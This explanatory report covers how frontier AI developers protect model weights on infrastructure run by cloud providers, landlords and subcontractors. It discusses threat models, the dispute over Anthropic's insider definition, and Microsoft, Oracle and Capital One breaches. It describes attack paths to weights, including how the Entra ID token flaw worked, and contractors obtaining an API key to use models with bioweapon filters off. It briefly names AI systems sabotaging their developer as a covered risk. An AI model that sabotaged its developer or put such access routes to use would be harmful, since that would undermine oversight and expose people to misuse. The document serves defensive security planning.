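# Securing frontier AI models on cloud, neocloud and colocation infrastructure run by others

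## Who owns and runs the computers behind frontier models

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training one produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which fill terabytes of storage for the largest models. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the rules and monitoring that its maker applies to ordinary users. A thief needs little else, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights. RAND estimated that running a stolen model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how its parts fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of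 the best models of its day leaked irreversibly.

The company that trains a model, its developer, often keeps the weights on machines it does not own. It buys capacity from providers, outside companies that supply computers or the buildings that house them. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had contracted for 15 gigawatts of computing by October 2026. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and 9.6 gigawatts would supply about seven million homes.

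### One cluster, layer by layer

A training cluster consists of tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips wired together to work on a single job. Several companies may control different parts of the cluster, and the kind of access each company has depends on which part it controls.

The land and the building are the bottom layer. The landlord decides who enters the site, which doors a badge opens and which other companies rent space in the building. The next layer is power and cooling, which includes substations, generators, pumps and the pipes that carry coolant to the racks. The operator of this equipment has staff and contractors working within reach of the machines, though they don't need access to the data on them.

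The racks hold the servers and their AI chips, which may be graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A person who can open a rack can remove a drive or attach a device to a server. The network connects the chips to one another and the cluster to the outside world, and its operator can watch or redirect traffic. The control plane is the software and accounts that create, configure and manage customers' machines. A control plane administrator can restart a server from another continent or change which software it loads at startup.

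In nearly every arrangement, the developer owns only the top layer, which includes the training code, the software that answers users' requests, and the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper that proposes a way to scramble weights in chip memory, describes the same division, in which the developer controls its own server or virtual machine and the software on it, while the provider owns and operates the physical servers, the links between chips and the neighbouring machines. An attacker who controls the hardware or the network therefore does not have to break the developer's software to reach the weights, and that software cannot keep such an attacker out without help from the hardware.

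### What each kind of provider leaves to the developer

A hyperscaler is a very large general cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Hyperscalers commonly rent out virtual machines, which are computers that exist in software. Several virtual machines can share one physical server. The developer controls what runs inside the virtual machine, while the hyperscaler controls the virtualisation layer that creates it and everything below that layer.

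Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale. Many sell bare metal, meaning whole physical servers on which the provider runs no virtualisation layer. The developer installs the operating system and so controls one more layer of the stack. The neocloud still runs the network and the control plane, and is responsible for the server's physical safety.

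Colocation leaves the developer with the most to own and run. The developer rents space, power and cooling in a building that another company runs, often alongside other tenants (the customers who share a facility or a cloud), and installs its own racks. The landlord controls entry to the building and runs the power and cooling equipment. The developer's engineers may live far from the site, so it often also buys remote hands, a service in which technicians employed by another company handle the machines on the developer's instructions, for example to swap a failed drive or reseat a cable.

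| Layer | Colocation | Bare metal from a neocloud | Virtual machine from a hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Landlord | Neocloud or its landlord | Hyperscaler or its landlord |
| Power and cooling | Landlord | Neocloud or its landlord | Hyperscaler or its landlord |
| Racks and chips | Developer, or a company that leases them to it | Neocloud or its financiers | Hyperscaler |
| Network | Developer inside its racks, others outside | Neocloud | Hyperscaler |
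| Control plane | Developer | Neocloud | Hyperscaler, including the virtualisation layer |
| Operating system and model software | Developer | Developer | Developer, inside the virtual machine |

The table gives the usual pattern, but real contracts depart from it. "Hyperscaler" and "neocloud" name types of company, while "colocation" and "bare metal" name what a customer buys. Hyperscalers sell bare metal too, and some neoclouds sell virtual machines. Checking who owns and runs each layer is therefore more reliable than going by the provider's label.

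### Anthropic's suppliers in late 2026

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it published a share prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its rival OpenAI has filed only confidentially. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, drew the larger deals out of the document:

| Provider | What Anthropic gets | Stated size | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs on equipment leases | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, first capacity in 2026 |
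| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, with Trainium among its chips | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |

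The chain of companies is shortest at the hyperscalers. Amazon and Google each design an AI chip, run a cloud on it and sell computing on it directly. They also compete with Anthropic, their customer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and computing needs and use it in their own strategies. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models. The warning concerns commercial intelligence, a much smaller matter than theft of weights, but both risks arise because the provider can see things about its tenant that an ordinary competitor cannot.

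Anthropic gets other capacity through a longer chain of companies. Google designs the TPU chips. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that pieced the structure together from other companies' filings, a separate financing company with about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) described the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as arranging a debt of roughly the same size, for chips reportedly bound for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors also lists among Anthropic's commitments a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts on a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, a company that began in bitcoin mining, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. A lender or leasing company is unlikely to have staff in the data centre, but its title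 to the hardware could matter when a lease ends or a borrower defaults, because someone must then decide what happens to equipment that has held model weights.

Under its newest approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases computing from outside partners, who secure the land, power and facilities and continue to manage the sites. Forlini describes this as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centres, which is only partly true. The approach reduces Anthropic's dependence on competitors, but outsiders still work inside the buildings.

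Anthropic agreed to the Lambda deal before Lambda had secured a lease on the facility that would house the models. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end $34.9 billion of the $41.3 billion agreement if Lambda does not secure the lease in time. Better Data Center Project could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 of Anthropic's 15 gigawatts of capacity to specific sites. For the rest, a developer can judge the provider's reputation and the wording of the contract, but it cannot yet inspect the site.

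### A competitor as landlord

Anthropic rents capacity at the Colossus computers in Memphis from SpaceX, a direct rival that owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported at the time that xAI would continue its own work at Colossus 2, a separate supercomputer. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the agreements give Anthropic capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", so the two developers do not appear to be cleanly split between the machines.

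The consultancy IDC (2026) describes the Colossus capacity as one concentrated block of power, facilities, networking, operations and GPUs. A single company controls every layer beneath Anthropic's software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* reproduces Anthropic's statement that the capacity would serve its Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. To serve them from Colossus, Anthropic has to load Claude's weights into machines that a rival owns and maintains.

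The first agreements were worth $1.25 billion a month. By late October, payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Anthropic accounted for 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, if Bloomberg has correctly identified it as the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, put the two customers' combined share of SpaceX's income at more than half in late November.

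That money gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep its tenant's trust, arguably stronger than that of a provider with thousands of small customers. But an individual employee who has a grievance or is being paid by an outsider may not share the company's motive. Either side can also leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by contrast, bind it for years unless the provider commits a serious breach or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver.

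Google runs one of the largest clouds in the world, yet it reportedly pays SpaceX around $920 million a month for computing. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, names a third developer, Reflection AI, as another tenant. Since even a hyperscaler like Google can be a tenant in someone else's data centre, a developer that buys computing from a hyperscaler should ask which building its machines are in and who runs it.

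### Why serving exposes weights more widely than training

Developers use their computers both to train models and to serve them, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests (also called inference). Training and serving expose the weights in different ways. During training, according to Jain and colleagues, the weights change continuously and stay within a small number of tightly managed clusters. Once the model is finished, its weights no longer change, and the developer copies them to many machines. Each group of machines loads the weights into chip memory when the service starts and keeps them there while it answers requests, possibly millions of them. Because the same data passes through repeatedly, an attacker with a foothold near one of those chips can capture it in parts and assemble a full copy.

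Demand and law both lead developers to put copies of the weights in more places. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic said that its agreement with Amazon would add serving capacity in Europe and Asia. Customers in regulated industries also often have to keep their data within a particular country or region. Each new region adds a site with its own technicians and jurisdiction. RAND adds that a commercial model has to be available online at nearly all times, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, because several terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a stolen document.

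Training clusters and serving sites do differ, but the difference is easy to overstate. Jain and colleagues, who built a defence for serving, assume without measuring it that developers keep training clusters under close control. A training cluster on rented land is exposed to its landlord in the same way as a serving site. It may also hold an unreleased model and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The few sites with unreleased models are therefore the most valuable targets, although attackers have the most ways in through the many serving sites.

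A developer also cannot always sort its sites into the two kinds. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus, and Forlini reports that it has built its own software to assign work to chips across its clouds. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use for at least 66 per cent. A provider that a developer approved for public models could be holding something more sensitive a few months later, unless the developer's scheduling software prevents this.

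### RAND's five security levels

How well any of these sites protects weights depends on who is trying to take them. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the skill and resources behind them, and set a security level (SL) against each:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs.
- **SL2** should stop most professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or do not single out their victim.
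- **SL3** should stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **SL4** should stop the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of capable states.
- **SL5** should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions, the few states that can spend years and very large sums on one target.

RAND describes its security levels as thresholds along a continuum, so a system can fall between two levels. It wrote its measures for AI developers to implement themselves, but on rented infrastructure the provider controls many of them because it hires the technicians, decides who can enter and runs the switches. A developer that claims SL3 for a rented cluster is therefore vouching for the provider's employees as well as its own, and at Colossus the provider is a competitor.

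## Deciding which people at the provider to defend against

RAND's levels rank attackers by skill and resources. On rented machines, a developer also has to consider what access an attacker starts with, because someone who works in the building can skip most of what a distant hacker has to do. Five kinds of attacker can reach the weights through a provider.

| Attacker | Access at the start | What the attacker still has to do |
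|---|---|---|
| Outsider who breaks in through the provider | None, then whatever the hacked account or system can reach | Get from the provider's systems to the machines that hold weights |
| Corrupt or coerced employee | A badge, a login or administrator rights, and knowledge of the routines | Misuse those rights without colleagues or logs giving the theft away |
| Subcontractor | Entry to the site or a support account, usually for one task | Stretch a narrow permission into a wider one |
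| Another tenant | A customer account on the same cloud, or racks in the same hall | Cross the barrier between customers |
| The provider itself, on executive orders | Every layer beneath the developer's software, and authority over guards, logs and staff | Read the weights out of the machine and keep the operation secret |

The developer's software can't distinguish an outsider using an engineer's stolen password from a corrupt engineer, so limiting what any one engineer can do helps against both. An intelligence service can also coerce a technician by threatening their family, which gives it the use of the technician's badge and routine with little effort. A developer that has planned only for greedy or resentful employees may not be prepared for one acting under pressure from a state.

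Subcontractors are easy to overlook because the developer often has no contract with them. Anthropic has had trouble with its vendors' contractors, though not in a data centre. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026 and it contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, and an API key gives no direct access to them, but a subcontractor who replaces drives in a data hall starts much closer to the weights.

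When the provider acts on executive orders, its executives can direct the people who run its guards, logs and vetting, which the other four adversaries have to get past. At Colossus, the corrupt employee, the neighbouring tenant and the executive could all come from SpaceX.

### The argument over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In November 2025, a public argument arose over whether a developer had promised to defend against its own hosts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules that ties safeguards to what its models can do. One tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is for models that could, among other things, significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 belongs to a different scale from RAND's similarly named SL3.

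Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, required measures that left the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams", internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that single out Anthropic, as well as roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker).

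A footnote to "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. Anthropic would guard against "basic" insiders, who cannot access systems that process weights, but not against a "sophisticated" insider, who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to such systems. The standard also applied to models in a partner's environment, and Anthropic had to document how those models would meet the same criteria.

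On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened its policy's exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to sophisticated insiders in general. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. A catastrophe caused by amateurs with biological weapons would require many people to have a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak (a prompt or trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to give them one than theft was. The few employees able to steal a model added little risk. The other danger that ASL-3 covered, AI systems sabotaging the company from within, generally did not depend on stolen weights. In the same month, Anthropic first applied the standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

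Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was breaking this policy. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), reasons as follows:

1. The policy promises protection from corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Google, Amazon or Microsoft.
2. "Insider" means someone who works at Anthropic, so the footnote does not exclude a cloud company's staff.
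3. Anthropic sells Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and had just announced it on Microsoft's. Copies of the weights therefore probably sit in many ordinary data centres, where Anthropic is unlikely to have its own cameras or entry logs that the host cannot alter.
4. A senior executive at one of those companies could get a team to the machines, for instance by editing an entry log or by redirecting a new copy of Claude to a server of the team's choosing.
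5. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic itself had published a paper on what it would take to make this close to impossible, and Habryka believed that most data centres did not yet do what it described.

Habryka objected that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised in its policy. He did not think the hosting arrangement itself was especially reckless. He also said openly that he had long doubted whether the policy predicted Anthropic's priorities, and that he wanted other people to see this too.

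Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all of Anthropic's deployments, including those on clouds, and that the company had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. Habryka says Clinton then answered briefly in private that the May update dealt with the concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders.

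Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the attack was out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. He thought "insider" naturally described anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, and cited the definition used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. With models at that level, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists. He thought a developer needed to stop most opportunistic thieves to contain that threat, and that a theft by Google or Amazon would not add appreciably to the risk.

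### Habryka's numbers

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, whereas he and the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. He gave even odds that at least one of the three cloud companies had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. These are one person's guesses. He did not count job roles at the providers or derive the 6 per cent from past cases, and a reader could halve or double any of these figures without contradicting known evidence.

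Karnofsky disputed the headcount. He thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition, and he did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the footnote covers access to "systems that process model weights", rather than authorised access to the weights themselves. This could include a data centre manager who can walk up to the server but has never had permission to look at the weights.

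Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy was worded differently. His narrower definition excludes fewer people, which puts most of the hosts' staff back among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. Whether Anthropic kept its promise then depends on whether those staff could steal the weights. Karnofsky guessed that someone who could log in to the same machines without permission to see the weights would find it quite difficult to steal them, though he was not confident. Habryka guessed the opposite, and was not very confident either.

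### Testing the two readings

Habryka's argument about the wording is stronger than Karnofsky's. The footnote that defines insiders is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and the change log's justification for the exclusion is that only a small number of "employees" could steal a model. A person reading either passage would think of Anthropic's own employees. One commenter under the post also searched RAND's report on weight security, which the policy cites as guidance, and found that its examples of insider threats are almost always employees. Habryka had also asked between five and fifteen people and several chatbots, none of whom shared Karnofsky's reading, but this evidence is weaker because he chose whom to ask.

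Karnofsky's reading is easier to justify as security practice than by the ordinary meaning of the words. A cloud engineer with administrator rights is much more like an employee than an outside intruder, and the defences are much the same: background checks, logs, and rules that require a second person to approve an action. But Karnofsky justified caring less about insiders partly by arguing that a company has its own reasons to keep them few and well vetted. Anthropic can vet, monitor and dismiss its own engineers, but it relies on Amazon to do this for Amazon's engineers and has to trust that Amazon's reasons are as strong as its own.

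Anthropic may have had a better defence in another clause, which excludes about ten well-resourced non-state groups capable of zero-day attacks. It excludes them because the model would add little to their ability to do harm, and it is hard to see what help a company like Google would have needed from Claude to do harm in 2025. Habryka dismissed the clause partly because a host's team would not need zero-days, but it covers groups capable of such attacks whatever method they use. Habryka's other objection, that too many companies would qualify if Google and Amazon did, still has some force given the limit of about ten. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this clause in their replies under the post.

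The factual part of Habryka's case remains unproven. Claude's availability in a cloud region shows that the host serves it there, but not how the servers are set up. Amazon claims that its own staff have no way to read customer data on its Nitro servers. Anthropic published nothing in the exchange that would let an outsider check Clinton's assurance. A fair conclusion is that the policy led ordinary readers to expect a protection that Anthropic did not mean to promise, and that nobody has publicly shown whether a host's team could have taken the weights.

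Criminal groups often break in by taking over the account of someone who already has access. So on either reading, a developer that keeps organised cybercrime on its list of threats, as Anthropic did, still has to limit what a privileged account can do, even if it leaves insiders out.

Habryka suggested three fixes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major computing providers, a different word for "insider", or at least a definition of the word. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the policy's next version. Most of the argument would have been unnecessary if the policy had named both the employer and the access of the people it meant. That is the safest wording for a developer writing its own list, as in "technicians employed by the landlord who can open our racks".

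### What current policies say about hosts

Anthropic removed the disputed text when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, contains neither the list of attackers nor the requirement about partners' environments. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". It says fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, and that it would rather specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should address.

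In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections but weakened its promises about future ones. The policy now includes security at RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to following.

Two passages among the recommendations bear on hosts. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, even insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The passage refers to "employees and other insiders" and then to "employees and contractors", but doesn't specify whether a cloud company's staff belong to either group. At the same threshold, the policy would not require companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime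 to treat one another as threats to their weights. The recommendation therefore gives a reason to take rival developers such as Google or SpaceX off the list of attackers only if such a regime exists.

Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, gives more concrete terms. It says that vendors which store, process or host its data or infrastructure must keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Anthropic's supplier code of conduct also requires them to apply equivalent standards along their own supply chains, though the code covers legal compliance, labour, sourcing and data protection. These terms address careless hosts and, to some extent, subcontractors. They do not mention a host whose executives order a theft, and an auditor checking routine procedures would be unlikely to detect such a host.

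Outsiders who want to know which attackers Anthropic now plans for can look in two other places. The company's first Risk Report under the new policy has an appendix on the security of model weights, which lists notable controls. Anthropic says its compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, also covers weight protection. The policy requires the company to keep its practice in line with what a Risk Report describes or report noteworthy changes, so the reports are a better basis for questions about hosting than the policy is.

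Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, used RAND's levels for its security recommendations. RAND usually gives employees as its examples of insiders, so the question that divided Habryka and Karnofsky could arise under DeepMind's framework too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for stronger security controls once a model reached the "High" capability level. That threshold determines when protection has to improve, but a developer that rents its machines still has to work out whose staff the controls must stop.

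The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet parts of the EU's AI Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. For unreleased models, the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights. A remote-hands technician plausibly counts as a contractor, but it is less clear whether a hyperscaler's own engineer does, so it would help for the developer to settle this in writing. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers an example framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, with placeholder sections for each developer to complete.

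### What the headcount does to the risk

Since the published texts leave the boundary vague, a developer has to count how many people at the provider could reach its weights. The gap between Habryka's two headcounts shows why the number matters. Suppose *n* people have access, and each has a chance *p* of being bribed, blackmailed, hacked or otherwise compromised in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one person is compromised that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

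The table uses the midpoints of Habryka's ranges, 75 and 2,500 people. The yearly chances per person are invented for illustration, since no public data gives the true figure for data centre staff.

| Yearly chance per person | 75 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 92% |

If the risk per person is 1 in 10,000, a developer might accept the total risk from 75 people, but the total for 2,500 people is more than one in five. The total depends almost as much on the guessed risk per person as on the number of people, so the table is better for comparing two arrangements than for estimating the risk of either.

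The assumption of independence means that one person's compromise doesn't change the likelihood of anyone else's, but real cases cluster. One phishing campaign can catch a whole team, and someone who has recruited one technician may ask for an introduction to another. If each person's risk stays the same, clustering lowers the chance that anyone is compromised but raises the chance that several people are. The higher chance of several compromises matters a great deal where the developer relies on a rule that two people must approve every sensitive action. A serious attacker will also look for people with debts or a grievance rather than choosing at random.

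The developer can also reduce the risk by limiting what a compromised person can do. Suppose 2,500 people have access, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, and controls stop nine out of ten compromised people from getting the weights out. The controls cut the yearly chance of a theft from 22 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, the same reduction as cutting the number of people with access from 2,500 to 250. A hyperscaler with a large workforce and strict technical limits can therefore be safer than a small neocloud where all thirty engineers have unrestricted access.

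The sum does not work when the provider acts on orders from its own executives, because one decision can involve the whole group at once. The people who carry it out may believe that they are doing authorised maintenance, so fewer staff and better vetting do little to prevent it. A developer that chooses to defend against this attacker has to use protections that the provider's executives cannot switch off, such as confidential computing if it works as intended, or keep its most valuable weights off that provider's machines.

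## What hyperscaler security failures show about trusting them

The technical limits that protect a developer on a hyperscaler's infrastructure can fail. Between 2021 and 2025, attackers or researchers got past such limits at Microsoft and Oracle in four well-documented cases. In each case, the weak point was an old key, account, interface or server that the company had left in service.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

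When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, which other services accept as proof of who the user is. The system signs its tokens with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can make tokens for any user it covers. In May 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began using a stolen Microsoft key to read other people's email. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558.

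The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped after a large outage linked to the procedure. Microsoft had no alert for old keys that were still active.

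Another mistake made the theft much worse. Microsoft published its consumer and business keys in one shared list, but did not properly update the software that had to tell them apart. Business mailboxes therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, and the thieves could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

The attackers were selective. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The State Department noticed on 15 June, a month after the first known access, and told Microsoft the next day. The department had paid for a licence with more detailed mailbox logs, and its security team had written its own alert rules for them. Few if any of the other victims had those logs. Microsoft revoked the key in late June and published its first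 account on 11 July.

Microsoft then gave the public an explanation of the theft that it could not support. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) named a crash dump, a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails, as the most probable source of the key. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key. It told the Board so in November, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. By then it had investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, partly because it lacked logs that could have shown this.

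The same group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through an engineer's device, which it had probably compromised before Microsoft bought the engineer's company. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, but has no direct evidence. If so, the group may have held the key for almost two years before anyone noticed.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found better designs at other providers. Google records as many of its tokens as it can in a database when it issues them, so it can reject any token it did not issue. Amazon's signing keys are narrow in scope, and each signed request authorises only one specific action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. The Board took these descriptions from meetings with the companies.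 If they are accurate, one stolen key would give an attacker far less access at those providers than it did at Microsoft.

### Russian intruders in Microsoft's corporate email

In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, and that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into Microsoft's own email. Microsoft (2024) described how in guidance for other defenders:

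1. The group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid triggering a block. It got into an old test account that had no second login check.
2. From there it took over an old test application that still had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate systems.
3. It used that application to give new applications of its own access to staff mailboxes.

The intruders read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion itself on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, by examining its mail logs. A week later, in its first public notice, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the intruders had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

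That was out of date by March, when Microsoft (2024) reported that the intruders had used information from the stolen email to access some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft still had no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosted had been compromised.

Some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft. According to CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive to US federal agencies, the intruders were using these to get into customers' systems, or trying to. The directive required affected agencies to reset the exposed credentials. When CISA (2024) published it on 11 April, it warned that organisations outside government might also have lost email. A developer that sends a storage password to its provider's support staff runs the same risk, however well the provider secures its machines.

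### The Entra ID flaw

Security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found the most far-reaching of these weaknesses in July 2025, while preparing conference talks. It was in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for businesses. Each customer has its own directory of users and administrators, and those administrators control whatever the customer runs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's internal services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users. The tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and they bypassed the login restrictions that customers had set.

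An older Microsoft interface failed to check which customer's directory a token came from. Mollema could request a token in his own test directory, change its directory and user numbers, and act as a user in another customer's directory. Directory numbers are public. Microsoft assigned user numbers in sequence, so an attacker could guess a valid one in minutes to hours. The attacker could then look up the directory's top administrators and impersonate one of them.

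With administrator rights, an attacker could take over anything the customer kept in Azure. Reading a directory through this interface left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes usually appeared there, but the entries looked much like those of a real administrator. Mollema tested the steps only in directories he was authorised to use. He thought customers on Microsoft's separate national clouds, which have their own signing keys, were probably safe from an attacker on the public cloud.

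Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft's internal records showed no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. The company published a notice on 4 September, which The Stack, a technology news site, called "bare-bones". The flaw's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Customers learned how the attack worked from Mollema's post, two months after the fix.

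### Oracle's disputed breach

Around 20 March 2025, a hacker offered nearly six million records for sale. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, said in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that the seller claimed to have taken encrypted passwords and key files from Oracle Cloud's login servers. Oracle told Cybersecurity Dive that "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud (OCI)", referring to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud.

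Oracle was more forthcoming in private. TechRadar's *Oracle says "obsolete servers" hacked, denies cloud breach* quotes an email in which Oracle told customers that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers that were never a part of OCI". Oracle added that the passwords on them were unusable because they were encrypted or scrambled. Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* calls the claim about OCI technically true, because the servers belonged to an older product, Oracle Cloud Classic. Oracle told some clients that the environment was last used in 2017, but the leaked data included records from late 2024 and 2025.

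The public learned of the legacy Oracle Cloud breach from the thief. The Record's *CISA warns of potential data breaches caused by legacy Oracle Cloud leak* reports that at least three customers confirmed to news outlets that their information was in the leak. Techzine, citing the security company CybelAngel, reports that the intruder had installed malware on the servers as early as January and that the breach was discovered at the end of February.

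In mid-April CISA (2025) still described the scope as unconfirmed. It warned especially about passwords that customers had written into scripts and automation tools, where they are hard to find and can give an intruder long-term access. The evidence indicates that the hacker did breach older login servers, but it does not show that they reached any customer's machines on OCI.

### Capital One's own mistake

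The 2019 breach at Capital One, a US bank that kept customer data on Amazon's cloud, began with a firewall that the bank had misconfigured in front of a web application. A former Amazon engineer used the error to obtain the temporary credentials that Amazon issues to a customer's machines. The bank had allowed those credentials to read far more of its storage than the firewall needed, and the engineer copied data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada.

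She did this in March. The bank found out in July, when an outsider emailed it a tip, and disclosed the breach later that month. Her old job had given her no access to the bank's data. Amazon did affect the outcome in one way. Its service for issuing credentials was easy to trick, and it released a more resistant version later that year. But the bank had chosen the permissions, and any customer can make the same mistake even if the provider's own systems are sound.

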